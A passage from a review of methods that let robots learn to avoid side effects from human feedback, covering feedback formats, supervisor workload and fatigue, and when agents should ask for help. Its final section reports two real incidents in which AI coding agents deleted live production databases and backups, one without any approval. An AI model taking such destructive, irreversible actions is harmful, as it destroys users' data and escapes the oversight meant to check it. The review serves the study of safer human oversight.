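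The loop printed in the journal contains another error. It continues while the budget lasts or all the gaps are below the threshold, so it would keep running when the text says to stop. It should continue while the budget lasts and at least one gap is above the threshold.

Even a correct measure overstates the forest's accuracy if it uses the answers the forest was trained on. It is better to test the forest by having it predict new answers before the supervisor gives them. If it gets 59 random questions right in a row, the team can be 95% confident that it is wrong on no more than about 5% of such questions. These questions have to be separate from the critical states, which AFS selects because the forest did badly there. When harm is rare, a 5% error rate is too lenient, because the errors could include every harmful action.

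Other stopping rules depend on the value of the next question. *Asking Easy Questions* describes a method that considers how easily a person can answer and determines when further questions become redundant or too burdensome. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each query counts as a burden, and the agent should ideally ask only when its learning stalls or gets worse. This is risky for side effects if progress means progress on the task, because a robot that pushes its box straight over the rug is progressing well and would have no reason to ask.

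### Allowing for the supervisor's mistakes

AFS assumes that every answer is correct. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) assumes instead that people make mistakes, and make more of them in some formats than in others. Its method treats feedback as a choice and estimates a separate reliability β for each format.

To find β, the researchers give a person a known goal, ask for feedback and calculate which β makes those answers most probable. Their experiments used four known goals with five answers each, followed by five answers about the goal the robot had to learn. Calibration therefore took four times as many answers as learning. That is not worthwhile for a single lesson but may be if the same person supervises the robot for months.

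The robot then asks the question with the largest expected information gain, which is how far it expects the answer to shift its beliefs. In the earlier example, the owner chooses between a straight route over the rug and a clean route around it, and the robot considers it equally likely that they do or don't care about the rug. Learning this for certain would provide 1 bit. The comparison provides about 0.54 bits on average when β is 0.5, but only about 0.04 bits when β is 0.1, in which case the robot may do better with another format.

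Ghosal and colleagues found that the best format depends on how reliable people are, even if β is the same for all formats. Demonstrations conveyed the most information when people were reliable, while comparisons conveyed the most when people made many mistakes. A careless demonstrator may pick any of many routes, most of which reveal little. In a comparison, the robot limits the choice to two routes whose difference matters.

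Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. A robot that overestimates a person's reliability takes their mistakes at face value and becomes confident in the wrong goal, while one that underestimates it mainly stays unsure for longer. A team that can't measure β should therefore set it low. Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors, such as thinking only about the near future, but not with overestimating the chance of a good outcome.

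Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and answered easy comparisons. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose between the two formats. The method does not account for the time and effort each answer takes, which the researchers leave to future work.

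### Weighing information against cost

In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023), the robot finds the most informative question in each of four formats: demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no ratings. It divides each question's expected information gain by the logarithm of the format's cost, then asks the question with the highest result.

The costs in the experiments were 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no rating. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the cost, a demonstration has to provide only 1.9 times as much information as a rating to be chosen, even though its cost is four times as high. If the costs were 200 and 50 instead, it would have to provide only 1.4 times as much. As with AFS, the choice of units changes what the robot asks, and a cost of 1 would make the formula divide by zero.

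When cost didn't matter, the robot asked for one demonstration and then mostly comparisons in three of the four simulated tasks. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar but fixed order, with demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. In the fourth task, where demonstrations weren't available, the robot asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. When costs were included, it asked more yes-or-no questions.

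Fitzgerald and colleagues found that INQUIRE learned more accurately on average than methods that used any single format or the fixed order. Choosing the format helped most when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position. A second demonstration from there is likely to repeat the first, so a robot limited to demonstrations soon stops learning. But the teacher was a program that answered as well as it could, and the robot could not choose the situation it asked about. INQUIRE also uses the same β for every format.

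| | AFS | Ghosal and colleagues | INQUIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the situation | Yes | Yes | No, only the question |
| Counts the cost of an answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allows for no answer | Yes | No | No |
| Allows for more mistakes in some formats | No | Yes | No |
| People in the tests | 30 with a robot arm | 7 | None |

### Harm and task cost in simulation

Anand and Saisubramanian compared AFS with the method by Ghosal and colleagues, but not with INQUIRE. They also tested robots that always used the format that required the least effort from the supervisor, always used the format most likely to get an answer, or asked about random states. AFS caused less harm than the best alternative, or about the same amount, in the city, the room with vases and the box-pushing task.

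The robots paid for this with longer trips. The table shows the average cost of completing the task, where most actions cost 1.

| Robot | City | Vases | Box-pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Fully informed | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |
| AFS, preprint | 49.2 | 63.0 | 46.2 |
| AFS, journal | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |

The journal article still concludes that AFS doesn't substantially affect the task, but in its city test the AFS robot's travel cost was 79% higher than the uninformed robot's and 26% higher than that of the fully informed robot, which already takes detours to avoid harm. The AFS robot was probably avoiding safe ground, or treating mildly harmful ground as severely harmful. The figures for the other robots are the same in both versions, so the changes to AFS made it slower in the city and faster among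 the vases.

The robot trained with Ghosal and colleagues' method took shorter trips but did more harm. According to Anand and Saisubramanian, its reward function didn't fully represent the penalties for mild and severe harm. The result therefore partly reflects how the robot stored what it learned, and doesn't show that its questions were worse. A fairer test would give both robots the same kind of penalty function and the same slack, and vary only how they choose questions.

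The workshop paper also suggests that a good fixed format can match AFS. In the room with avoidable vases, always asking for corrections with severity let the robot predict harm with 100% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for AFS. In the Atari game Freeway, demonstrations alone did about as well as AFS. Gaze alone had high overall accuracy but an F-1 score of 0 for severe harm, which occurred in only about 4,000 of some 304,000 states.

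The case for AFS therefore depends on how much effort it saves the supervisor, which the simulations can't establish. Under the workshop paper's assumptions, approval takes the most effort of any format and demonstrations take the least. Participants in the later robot-arm study rated them the other way round.

### The robot-arm study

Thirty people aged 18 to 72 taught a robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box to two bins without hitting the objects in between. Hitting a fragile object was mild harm with the toy and severe harm with the box. The box could also do mild harm to sturdier objects. Each person first answered four sample questions in each of four formats: approval, corrections, demonstrations and rankings. They then rated each format on how likely they would be to answer in it and how much effort it took. These ratings gave the robot its feedback preference model.

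Each person then trained the robot in four ways, in varying order. The table gives workload on a scale from 1 to 7, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training method | Mean penalty | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| AFS | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 (0.12) |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 (0.19) |
| AFS with demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 (0.19) |
| AFS with random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 (0.15) |

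In one restricted version of AFS, the robot asked about random states but could still choose the format. The penalty was three times as high as with full AFS, which is good evidence that choosing the states helps. In the other, the robot chose the states but could use only demonstrations, and the penalty was almost as high as in the first version. This shows that AFS is better than demonstrations alone, which had already done poorly in simulation, but it doesn't show that switching formats is better than using one good format throughout.

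The advantage over Ghosal and colleagues' method is much less certain. Across all 30 people, the total penalty was 115 with AFS and 150 with their method, a difference of about seven mild collisions. Anand and Saisubramanian don't report a significance test for the penalties, but one can be calculated from the standard errors. The standard error for Ghosal and colleagues' method is zero, so every participant's penalty was 5. The average difference of 1.17 per participant therefore has the same standard error as the AFS penalty, 1.21. A paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.34, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

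AFS was also less predictable. Its mean penalty was 3.83 with a standard error of 1.21, so at least one AFS-trained robot must have incurred a penalty of about 15 or more, three times the penalty with the other method. Someone with one very valuable vase might prefer the other method, even though its average penalty was slightly higher.

The workload results are similarly weak. Ratings differed significantly across the four methods (p = 0.014), but the only significant pairwise difference reported was between AFS with random states and Ghosal and colleagues' method (p = 0.033). The lower rating for full AFS, 2.34 against 2.64, is encouraging but does not establish that it is easier for the supervisor. The method with the lowest workload also had the highest penalty, so questions that are easy to answer aren't necessarily useful.

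Participants rated the AFS robot's competence at 7.04 on a scale from 1 to 9, significantly above 5.88 for both restricted versions but close to 6.68 for Ghosal and colleagues' method. They rated its questions less favorably, giving 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 7 for whether it asked about the states they considered important and 3.79 for whether its formats suited them. Both ratings are below the midpoint of 4, although Anand and Saisubramanian read them as a sign that the questions matched people's preferences.

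The study supports the claim that AFS reduces harm compared with random states or demonstrations alone, but not the broader claims that it causes less harm and requires less work than the best existing alternative.

### Newer combinations of formats

Two methods from October 2026 combine formats to fill a gap in what the robot knows. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that a correction changes many things at once. If the owner pushes the robot away from a vase, its path may also move closer to the wall and further from the table, and the robot can't tell which change the owner wanted. They also let people edit the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. If the owner moves only the vase, the robot can tell that the correction is about the vase. Ngui and colleagues found that such edits can teach preferences that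 corrections alone cannot, including preferences about how objects relate to each other. But the owner has to be able to move the object, which is difficult with something like a staircase.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot ask follow-up questions when a person's teaching has left some features unclear. For example, someone who demonstrates a careful route around the rug may not have thought about the distance to the table. The robot then asks for a comparison that targets the unclear feature, rather than another demonstration, and explains what to pay attention to. In simulation, targeting the questions beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with people, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together.

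These methods give a clearer reason to switch formats than the AFS formula does. The formula picks one format for an entire batch, based partly on how closely the forest matched the latest answers in each format. A robot could combine the approaches by using AFS to find the clusters where its predictions fail, then choosing the format that would resolve its particular confusion there.

### Assumptions to check before using AFS

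AFS assumes that any feedback the supervisor gives is immediate and accurate. If an answer arrives late, the robot may attach it to the wrong state. A wrong answer adds a bad label and creates a gap between answer and prediction, so the robot asks more questions about that cluster. This can help if the later answers correct the mistake. If the supervisor keeps contradicting themselves, or the features leave out what makes an action harmful, the gap will never close and the cluster will keep using up the budget. An engineer should therefore cap the number of questions per cluster and inspect any cluster whose gap stays large after several rounds.

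The method also assumes that the burden on the supervisor and the chance of an answer are known and don't change. But a supervisor may be happy to guide the arm by hand in the morning and ignore the same request at dinner, and ratings collected after four sample questions may not predict how people feel after many more. Anand and Saisubramanian acknowledge that willingness could depend on the situation but consider it hard to estimate accurately. The robot could at least update its estimates from the requests people ignore and the time they take to answer.

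The supervisor's effort also takes several forms, which a single number would hide. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the number of answers, the time per question and cognitive load as separate measures. Offering more formats may add to the cognitive load. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that richer feedback can speed up learning but demands more mental effort than simple comparisons.

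Anand and Saisubramanian tested AFS only where they could divide the world into separate states. In the robot-arm study, they used tape to mark the table into cells, each a possible position of the robot's hand. A robot that moves freely has no such list of states to cluster, and a person can more easily judge a whole movement than one instant of it. The researchers leave extending AFS to continuous movement for future work. Until then, a team can lay a coarse grid over the room, but cells that are too large will mix safe and harmful positions, and cells that are too small will require far more answers.

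## The supervisor's workload and when to call on them

Any method that weighs the value of a question against the burden on the supervisor needs an estimate of that burden, and so far the estimates have mostly been guesses. Answering takes time and mental effort, and some formats also require the supervisor to keep watching between answers. For example, judging a recorded move on a screen may take only five seconds but require hard thought, while a supervisor who stands by to correct the robot may step in only twice in an hour but have to watch it the whole time.

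### Measuring time, effort and watching

Response time is the easiest of these to measure, because a program can record when a question appears and when the answer arrives, but it is harder to interpret. If a supervisor who took eight seconds to answer now takes three, they may have learned the task or stopped looking. To tell which, a team needs to measure the error rate with questions whose answers it already knows. It could mix in ten recorded moves that plainly soil the rug. If the supervisor objects to all ten, the team can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 26% of such moves. That limit is loose, but the team would quickly spot a supervisor who approves everything.

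Researchers usually measure mental effort by asking people about it. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they did. Many studies report only the average, which can hide a high rating on one scale. A supervisor who rates mental demand at 6 out of 7 and everything else at 1 has a lower average (1.8) than one who rates every scale at 2.

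People fill in the questionnaire after the work, so they can overlook a few very hard minutes in a long easy stretch. They also can't report lapses they didn't notice. A secondary task avoids both problems. While working, the person also does a small extra task, such as pressing a key whenever a light changes colour, and the program times their reactions. Cognitive load is the share of working memory in use, so a more demanding main task should leave less memory for the light and slow their reactions.

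Watching for rare events is demanding, and people miss more of them as time passes. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reviewed studies in which people rated the workload of such tasks as high even though they rarely had to act.

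### Workload by format

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), used both self-ratings and a secondary task to compare four kinds of feedback. Of the 144 people whose data they kept, half taught a program to land a lunar module upright between two flags, and half worked on captions for photographs. Each person answered five questions for each kind of feedback, and the order of the kinds varied from person to person.

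In the lunar task, participants flew a landing themselves (demonstration), gave a recorded landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (approval), chose the better of two landings (ranking), or marked the best stretch of one landing with a slider. Throughout, they also pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink.

People rated marking the best part as the most demanding format in both tasks. It also took the longest and caused the most frustration. In the lunar task, people found rankings harder than approval, and rankings took longer than approval or demonstrations. Demonstrations were among the easiest formats to use, although Koppol and colleagues had expected effort to grow with the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a demonstration. They suggest that a person flying the module doesn't consider every possible flight before pressing a key.

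Reaction times in the secondary task ranked the formats differently. In the lunar task, people reacted to the circle more slowly when demonstrating than when approving, although they did not rate demonstrations as significantly harder. With photographs, they reacted fastest while marking parts of the picture, the format they had rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues note that people spent longer on those questions, which may have given them more chances to respond to the circle. Reactions during demonstrations may have been slow partly because participants used the keyboard both to fly and to react. A team that relies only on ratings or only on reaction times could therefore choose the wrong format.

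The study is weaker evidence about corrections, because Koppol and colleagues tested only marking the best stretch, which they put in the same category. Replacing a robot's bad move with a better one may be much easier than deciding which part of a flight was best. People also preferred different formats for different tasks, choosing demonstrations for the lunar module and approval for the photographs.

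The robot-arm study by Anand and Saisubramanian is closer to the problem of side effects. Its 30 participants rated the workload of each feedback format on the NASA-TLX, using a seven-point scale. Approval averaged 2.11 and demonstrations 2.62. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.026) but is only about half a point, and both averages are near the "very low" end. No other pair of formats differed significantly, and format accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings.

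People gave those ratings after a few practice questions in a session of about an hour, so the ratings can't show which format they would find easier after a week. Demonstrating also meant moving the arm by hand, while approval required only a click, so part of the difference may be physical effort that a joystick would remove.

### When harder answers are worth the effort

An easy format may be a poor choice if its answers teach the agent little. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026), measured both how easy formats are to use and how much their answers teach. They showed people short videos with written descriptions, half of which contained errors. Each person had 30 minutes to check up to 100 descriptions using one of four methods: saying whether the description was right, selecting the wrong words, replacing the wrong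 words, or writing whatever they liked.

The researchers divided each description into parts, such as the person, the action and the object, and scored answers by the share of parts people handled correctly. Yes-or-no answers were by far the fastest, followed by selecting words. Free text scored highest overall, but yes-or-no answers did not score significantly lower than selecting or replacing words. The scoring favoured the longer formats because people who replaced words or wrote free text could earn extra credit for adding correct details, while a yes-or-no answer earned full credit or none.

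Shahriari and colleagues then trained two AI models, each of which had to decide whether a description matched its video.

| Feedback | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Selecting wrong words | 80% | 57% |
| Replacing wrong words | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free-text feedback produced the largest improvement, but yes-or-no answers achieved most of it with much less work. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no and didn't help any more. The researchers suggest that people may disagree about exactly which words are wrong, which gives the model a less consistent signal.

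These figures are a rough guide at best. The test used only ten videos, so a few unusual ones could change the ranking. The models also received the person's feedback along with the video and description, so a model could repeat the user's "no" as its own answer. The test therefore partly measures how well a model reads feedback rather than what it learned from it.

The researchers also tried to save effort by having a language model turn the shorter answers into full sentences. This worked for replaced words, raising Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%. With yes-or-no answers, accuracy fell from 65% to 26% because the language model had to make up what was wrong. Software can expand a supervisor's answer only if the answer already contains the information the full sentence needs. If an owner only rejects a route, a program that adds "because of the rug" may teach the robot something false.

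### How a tired supervisor can mislead the robot

The people in this experiment got faster as the session went on. Most of the speedup came between the first and second quarters, while quality held steady, which looks like practice. Quality fell in the last quarter, most of all for free-text answers, which became faster to give than word replacements and scored lower than either word selections or replacements.

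Shahriari and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue or loss of focus, but time pressure is another possible cause. Participants had 30 minutes to write 100 descriptions, or 18 seconds for each, and those writing free text had the most to do. The researchers had also excluded 13 participants whose average quality was below 60%, some of whom may have tired the most. Because the researchers did not train separate models on early and late answers, the experiment doesn't show that the decline harmed learning.

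A tired supervisor is likely to miss some of the harm a robot does, and rare events are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Once a robot has mostly learned to avoid the rug, harm becomes rare too, so its supervisor may be more likely to miss it.

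During corrections, the robot takes silence as approval, so every crossing the supervisor misses gets a "safe" label. The effect depends on how often the same harm comes up. If the supervisor misses 30% of many rug crossings at random, the forest predicts a penalty of about 7 for the rug instead of 10 and still avoids it. A forest that predicts categories will label the rug harmless once the supervisor misses more than half the crossings. If the robot passes a vase only once, a 30% miss rate leaves a 30% chance that it gets no warning.

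Late answers can do more damage, and the method by Saisubramanian and colleagues depends on immediate ones. Suppose the robot pushes the box along the straight route at one move per second, and moves 4, 5 and 6 cross the rug. The supervisor holds down a button to signal that the box is on the rug, but presses and releases it two seconds late, so the robot marks moves 6, 7 and 8 as harmful.

Only one of the three rug moves now has the right label, and two of the seven moves on bare floor are labeled wrong. The average penalty per move is 3.3 on rug and 2.9 on bare floor. The robot predicts a total penalty of 30 for the straight route and 40 for the clean route, which avoids the rug but takes four more moves. It therefore pushes the box over the rug, and more answers with the same delay would not change that choice. An engineer can measure the delay in a short trial and shift the labels back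 by that amount, or have the robot stop before it asks.

The supervisor's strictness can also drift. Someone who objects to every scuff mark in the morning may let them pass by the afternoon. If the robot asks about the living room first and the bedroom last, it will learn that scuffs matter only in the living room. Mixing questions from different rooms spreads the drift across all of them, and repeating a few early questions at the end shows how large the drift is.

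Two supervisors who take turns can cause the same problem even if neither is tired. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it tried to pick the right three cards in a game. Nearly everyone gave correct choices full marks, but people scored wrong choices differently. Nine gave credit only for cards that belonged to the solution, seven gave credit only for how closely the choice followed the rules, and 20 gave credit for both.

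Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's scores and used the formulas to train simulated learners. Some learners did significantly better than others, although every formula came from a reasonable way of scoring. People's familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference. The study links differences between supervisors to how well a learner performs, but not to workload. The scores people gave the robot on a card layout did not correlate with how hard they had found that layout, though they had seen the solution before they scored.

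Training supervisors to use a common standard can help, but the standard has to be simple. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught two groups different rules for comparing routes in a grid game. One group added up the points each route collected, and the other judged how far each route fell short of the best possible decisions. Both groups followed their rule well in that game. In a new game with different scoring, only the group that added up points still followed its rule significantly better than untrained people.

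Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder rule and then a second game tired people out. This fits with the people who learned that rule reporting more trouble focusing and following it. But the researchers did not vary fatigue separately, and the harder rule may be difficult to transfer. A household robot's supervisor will probably find it easier to apply "reject any move that leaves a mark" in a new room than a rule that requires estimating a move's future downsides.

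Habit is another risk, since a supervisor who has approved 200 harmless moves may press "yes" on the next one before looking at it. *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* (2020) suggests a way to test for this. In its 78-day field study, 18 people dismissed phone notifications by selecting the correct image. The researchers first put the images in random positions to measure performance before a habit formed. A team could similarly swap the "yes" and "no" buttons in a few test sessions and look for a jump in errors. Swapping them all the time would slow every answer and cause other mistakes. Software agents that ask permission before each action raise the same problem on a larger scale.

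The evidence that workload leads to worse answers, and through them to a worse agent, is therefore incomplete. Experiments with simulated teachers show that bad labels damage learning. In one, a robot failed to learn to avoid stairs when its teacher's threshold for stepping in was too high. Experiments with people show that attention and answer quality can decline. An experiment that joins the two is missing, though it would be simple to run. Researchers could have people supervise a robot for two hours, train one copy on answers from the first half hour and another on the same number of answers from the last half hour, and compare the harm each copy does.

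### What people say they will do

The main evidence that people are willing to give feedback comes from *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, CHI 2021), which surveyed people about robot vacuums and self-driving cars. According to Saisubramanian, the team recruited 500 people for a preliminary questionnaire and invited 300 of them to the main surveys. Besides giving feedback, people were generally willing to mark areas where the machine can operate safely and to rearrange the surroundings.

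*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) reports percentages from what appears to be the same survey, but with 180 valid responses per machine instead of 183. About 77% of respondents would tolerate a household robot that sprays water on the wall. For the car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would accept hard braking. About a third said they might trust the household robot less if the problem wasn't reduced over time.

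In the same survey, people were less willing to help when they had to pay. About 74% would put down a protective sheet for the household robot, but only 64% of those, or slightly less than half of all respondents, would pay $10 for one if the manufacturer didn't supply it. The survey did not ask whether people would give the robot hours of attention, but a similar drop seems likely there.

Respondents also agreed to the work without doing any of it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein discarded responses completed in under a minute, but a valid one could still have taken less time than answering ten questions from a robot. In Shahriari and colleagues' experiment, people did give feedback, for up to half an hour, and its quality had dropped by the end. They were mostly students working for extra credit, with no stake in the result. An owner who wants to keep a rug clean may try harder, although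 Shahriari and colleagues expect that even committed people will tire.

A product team should therefore treat the survey as evidence that owners will start answering requests. To find out whether owners keep answering, the team can track the share of requests they ignore each week after installation.

### Letting the robot ask for help

One person can't constantly watch many machines. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulated up to 300 cars and allowed 500 pieces of feedback for each. At ten seconds each, 150,000 pieces of feedback would take more than 400 hours. They call individual oversight on this scale impractical. Instead, each machine can work alone and call someone when it needs to.

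Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) developed one such method in *ThriftyDAgger*. The robot imitates a human operator and hands over control when a state is novel or risky. A state counts as novel when several copies of the robot's learned policy disagree about what to do, and as risky when a separate network estimates that the robot is unlikely to complete the task. The operator chooses how often the robot may ask for help, and the program sets the thresholds to match. If the limit is 1% of states, it sets each threshold at the level that only the top 1% of recent states exceeded.

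The operator keeps control until the estimated risk has fallen well below the level that triggered the request. Otherwise the robot might take over and request help again almost immediately. In a test of the method, ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Compared with the next best method, the robots performed 80% better and the people did 58% better at the game.

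Neither trigger would protect the rug, though. The box-pushing robot has crossed it many times, so it isn't novel, and crossing it doesn't put the task at risk. *UniIntervene* (2026), which detects when a robot has stopped making progress, wouldn't protect the rug either. An engineer could replace the estimate of task failure with the predicted penalty for side effects. The robot would then call someone before a move that its forest predicts would be harmful or that differs from anything the supervisor has judged.

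Basich and colleagues let a simulated delivery robot choose among four levels of autonomy instead of only between acting and asking. At the lowest level, a person does the job. At the next three, the robot asks for approval before acting, acts while a person watches, or acts alone. To choose a level, it learns how people respond in each kind of situation and weighs this against the effort their help takes. For example, it might cross a quiet road alone but still ask at a busy one.

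Approval interrupts the supervisor, while supervised action requires them to keep watching. A robot that counts a minute of each as equal work may choose the one its supervisor finds more tiring. Habitual approval is also more dangerous here than in ordinary training. If people approve everything at a busy crossing, the robot will infer that it can handle the crossing and stop asking. The approval process should therefore include some proposals known to be bad before anyone allows the robot to act alone.

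*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a third method, KnowNo, for robots whose plans come from a large language model. In one example, a robot has to put "the bowl" in a microwave when both a metal and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The language model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps every action above a threshold, goes ahead if only one remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

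The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses situations for which people have already supplied the right answer. With 19 such situations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the second-lowest probability that the model gave to a right answer. Suppose that probability is 0.28. If the model gives 0.60 to the straight route over the rug, 0.30 to the clean route and 0.10 to the corner route, the first two remain, so the robot asks.

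At least 90% of the time, the right action will then be among those the robot keeps, provided that new situations resemble the 19 old ones. This rate is an average over all situations, so it gives little assurance about rare harm. If the owner objects to the robot's plan in only one situation out of a hundred, the robot can be confidently wrong in all of those situations and still exceed the 90% target. A team can calibrate separately on situations that involve fragile or valuable objects, but it then has to collect enough of those situations.

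A fixed threshold also becomes unreliable when the owner's wishes change. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the robot's uncertainty as new answers arrive. When the person starts to behave differently, the robot becomes less certain and asks more often, so it learns the new behaviour sooner. This is useful if the owner has bought a more valuable rug. But answers can also change because the supervisor is tired, and the robot would then ask more just when the supervisor needs fewer requests. A daily limit would cap the requests, and the robot would use a safe default, such as taking the long way round, after reaching it.

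### Balancing interruptions and missed harm

The right number of requests depends on what an interruption costs and what it prevents. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 moves a day, ten of which would soil something if nobody stepped in. Each accident takes 15 minutes to clean up. An answer takes ten seconds, but the supervisor also needs 50 seconds to work out what the robot is doing and later return to their own work. Three thresholds might give these results:

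| Requests per day | Accidents prevented | Accidents missed | Total minutes, counting only the answers | Total minutes, with regained context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 92 | 100 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 | 37 | 70 |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 32 | 115 |

The totals include cleaning time. A team that counted only the time spent answering, and not the rest of the interruption, would choose 100 requests a day over 40, because the 60 extra answers take ten minutes and save 15 minutes of cleaning. If each interruption takes a full minute, those 60 requests take an hour, and 40 requests a day is the best of the three options. A person who watched for eight hours and still missed 30% of the accidents would spend 525 minutes in total, including 45 minutes of cleaning.

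The general rule is to ask when

probability of harm × cost of harm > cost of an interruption.

If an accident on the rug takes 15 minutes to clean up and a question interrupts the supervisor for one minute, the robot should ask whenever the probability of an accident exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. For a vase that costs ten hours' wages to replace, it should ask above 0.17%. Using the same threshold for all harms would therefore lead the robot to ask too often about the rug or too rarely about the vase.

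The rule assumes that asking always prevents the harm. If the supervisor wrongly approves one harmful move in five, a request prevents only 80% of the harm it would otherwise prevent, and the threshold for the rug rises to about 8%. More requests may make the supervisor less careful, so the team should check the error rate again whenever it lowers the threshold. The rule also needs the forest's probabilities to be accurate. If moves with a predicted 7% chance of harm do harm only 1% of the time, most of the interruptions are wasted.

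The calculation leaves out what the robot learns from each answer. An answer about one patch of rug can prevent accidents on every similar patch, so it makes sense for the robot to ask more often in the first few days and then raise the threshold for asking. If the number of requests doesn't fall, the robot probably isn't generalising from the answers, and its features are worth rechecking.

Grouping questions can save more time than a better threshold. If the robot asks its 40 questions in four batches of ten, the supervisor has to regain context four times instead of 40, and the work takes 10 minutes instead of 40. With batches of ten, 100 requests a day would take no more time overall than 40, because the 60 extra answers take 15 minutes and save 15 minutes of cleaning. This works only if the robot can put off the doubtful move, for instance by taking the clean route until someone answers.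 A robot that is already moving towards a vase has to stop and ask at once.

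## Permission prompts in software agents

Software agents also usually stop to ask for permission. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code takes a request in ordinary language, searches and edits a project's files, and runs commands on the user's computer. Other agents send messages, book trips and spend money. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent pauses before it runs a command or changes a file, and a permission prompt shows what it is about to do. The user can allow the action once, refuse it, or allow it and tell the program not to ask again.

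A permission prompt closely resembles approval feedback, in which the box-pushing robot asks whether it may move north. But the robot uses the answer to train its penalty function, while a permission prompt only releases or blocks one action, and the agent may learn nothing from the answer. The supervisor also sees less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), prompts about file edits often include a preview of the changes, while most prompts about commands show a single line of code.

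### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. In early 2026, he used Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of everything it has created. Grigorev had left this file on an old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing site on his new computer and began to create duplicates. Fortune (2026) traces the later damage to this small mistake.

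Grigorev describes what happened next in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and to show him the list first. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into the folder it was working in. The agent then suggested removing everything in the state file with one command instead of deleting items one by one. Grigorev agreed because he thought the file still listed only the duplicates, but it now listed the live site. The command deleted the course database and its automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of data, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Amazon, which hosted the site, still had a copy and took 24 hours to make it available.

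Too many prompts can't explain this loss. Grigorev was running the agent without permission checks, but it still proposed the destructive step, and he thought about it before approving. He teaches Terraform and knew exactly what the command does, but he didn't know what it would apply to, and the agent's question didn't include that information.

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had the chance to approve or refuse it. Founder Jeremy Crane published an account as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He also blamed the hosting company, Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway's interface let one call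 delete the data and the backups without confirmation, and that the agent's access keys reached beyond the test system. The disruption lasted 30 hours, and the data has since been restored, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

### How often people approve, interrupt or switch prompts off

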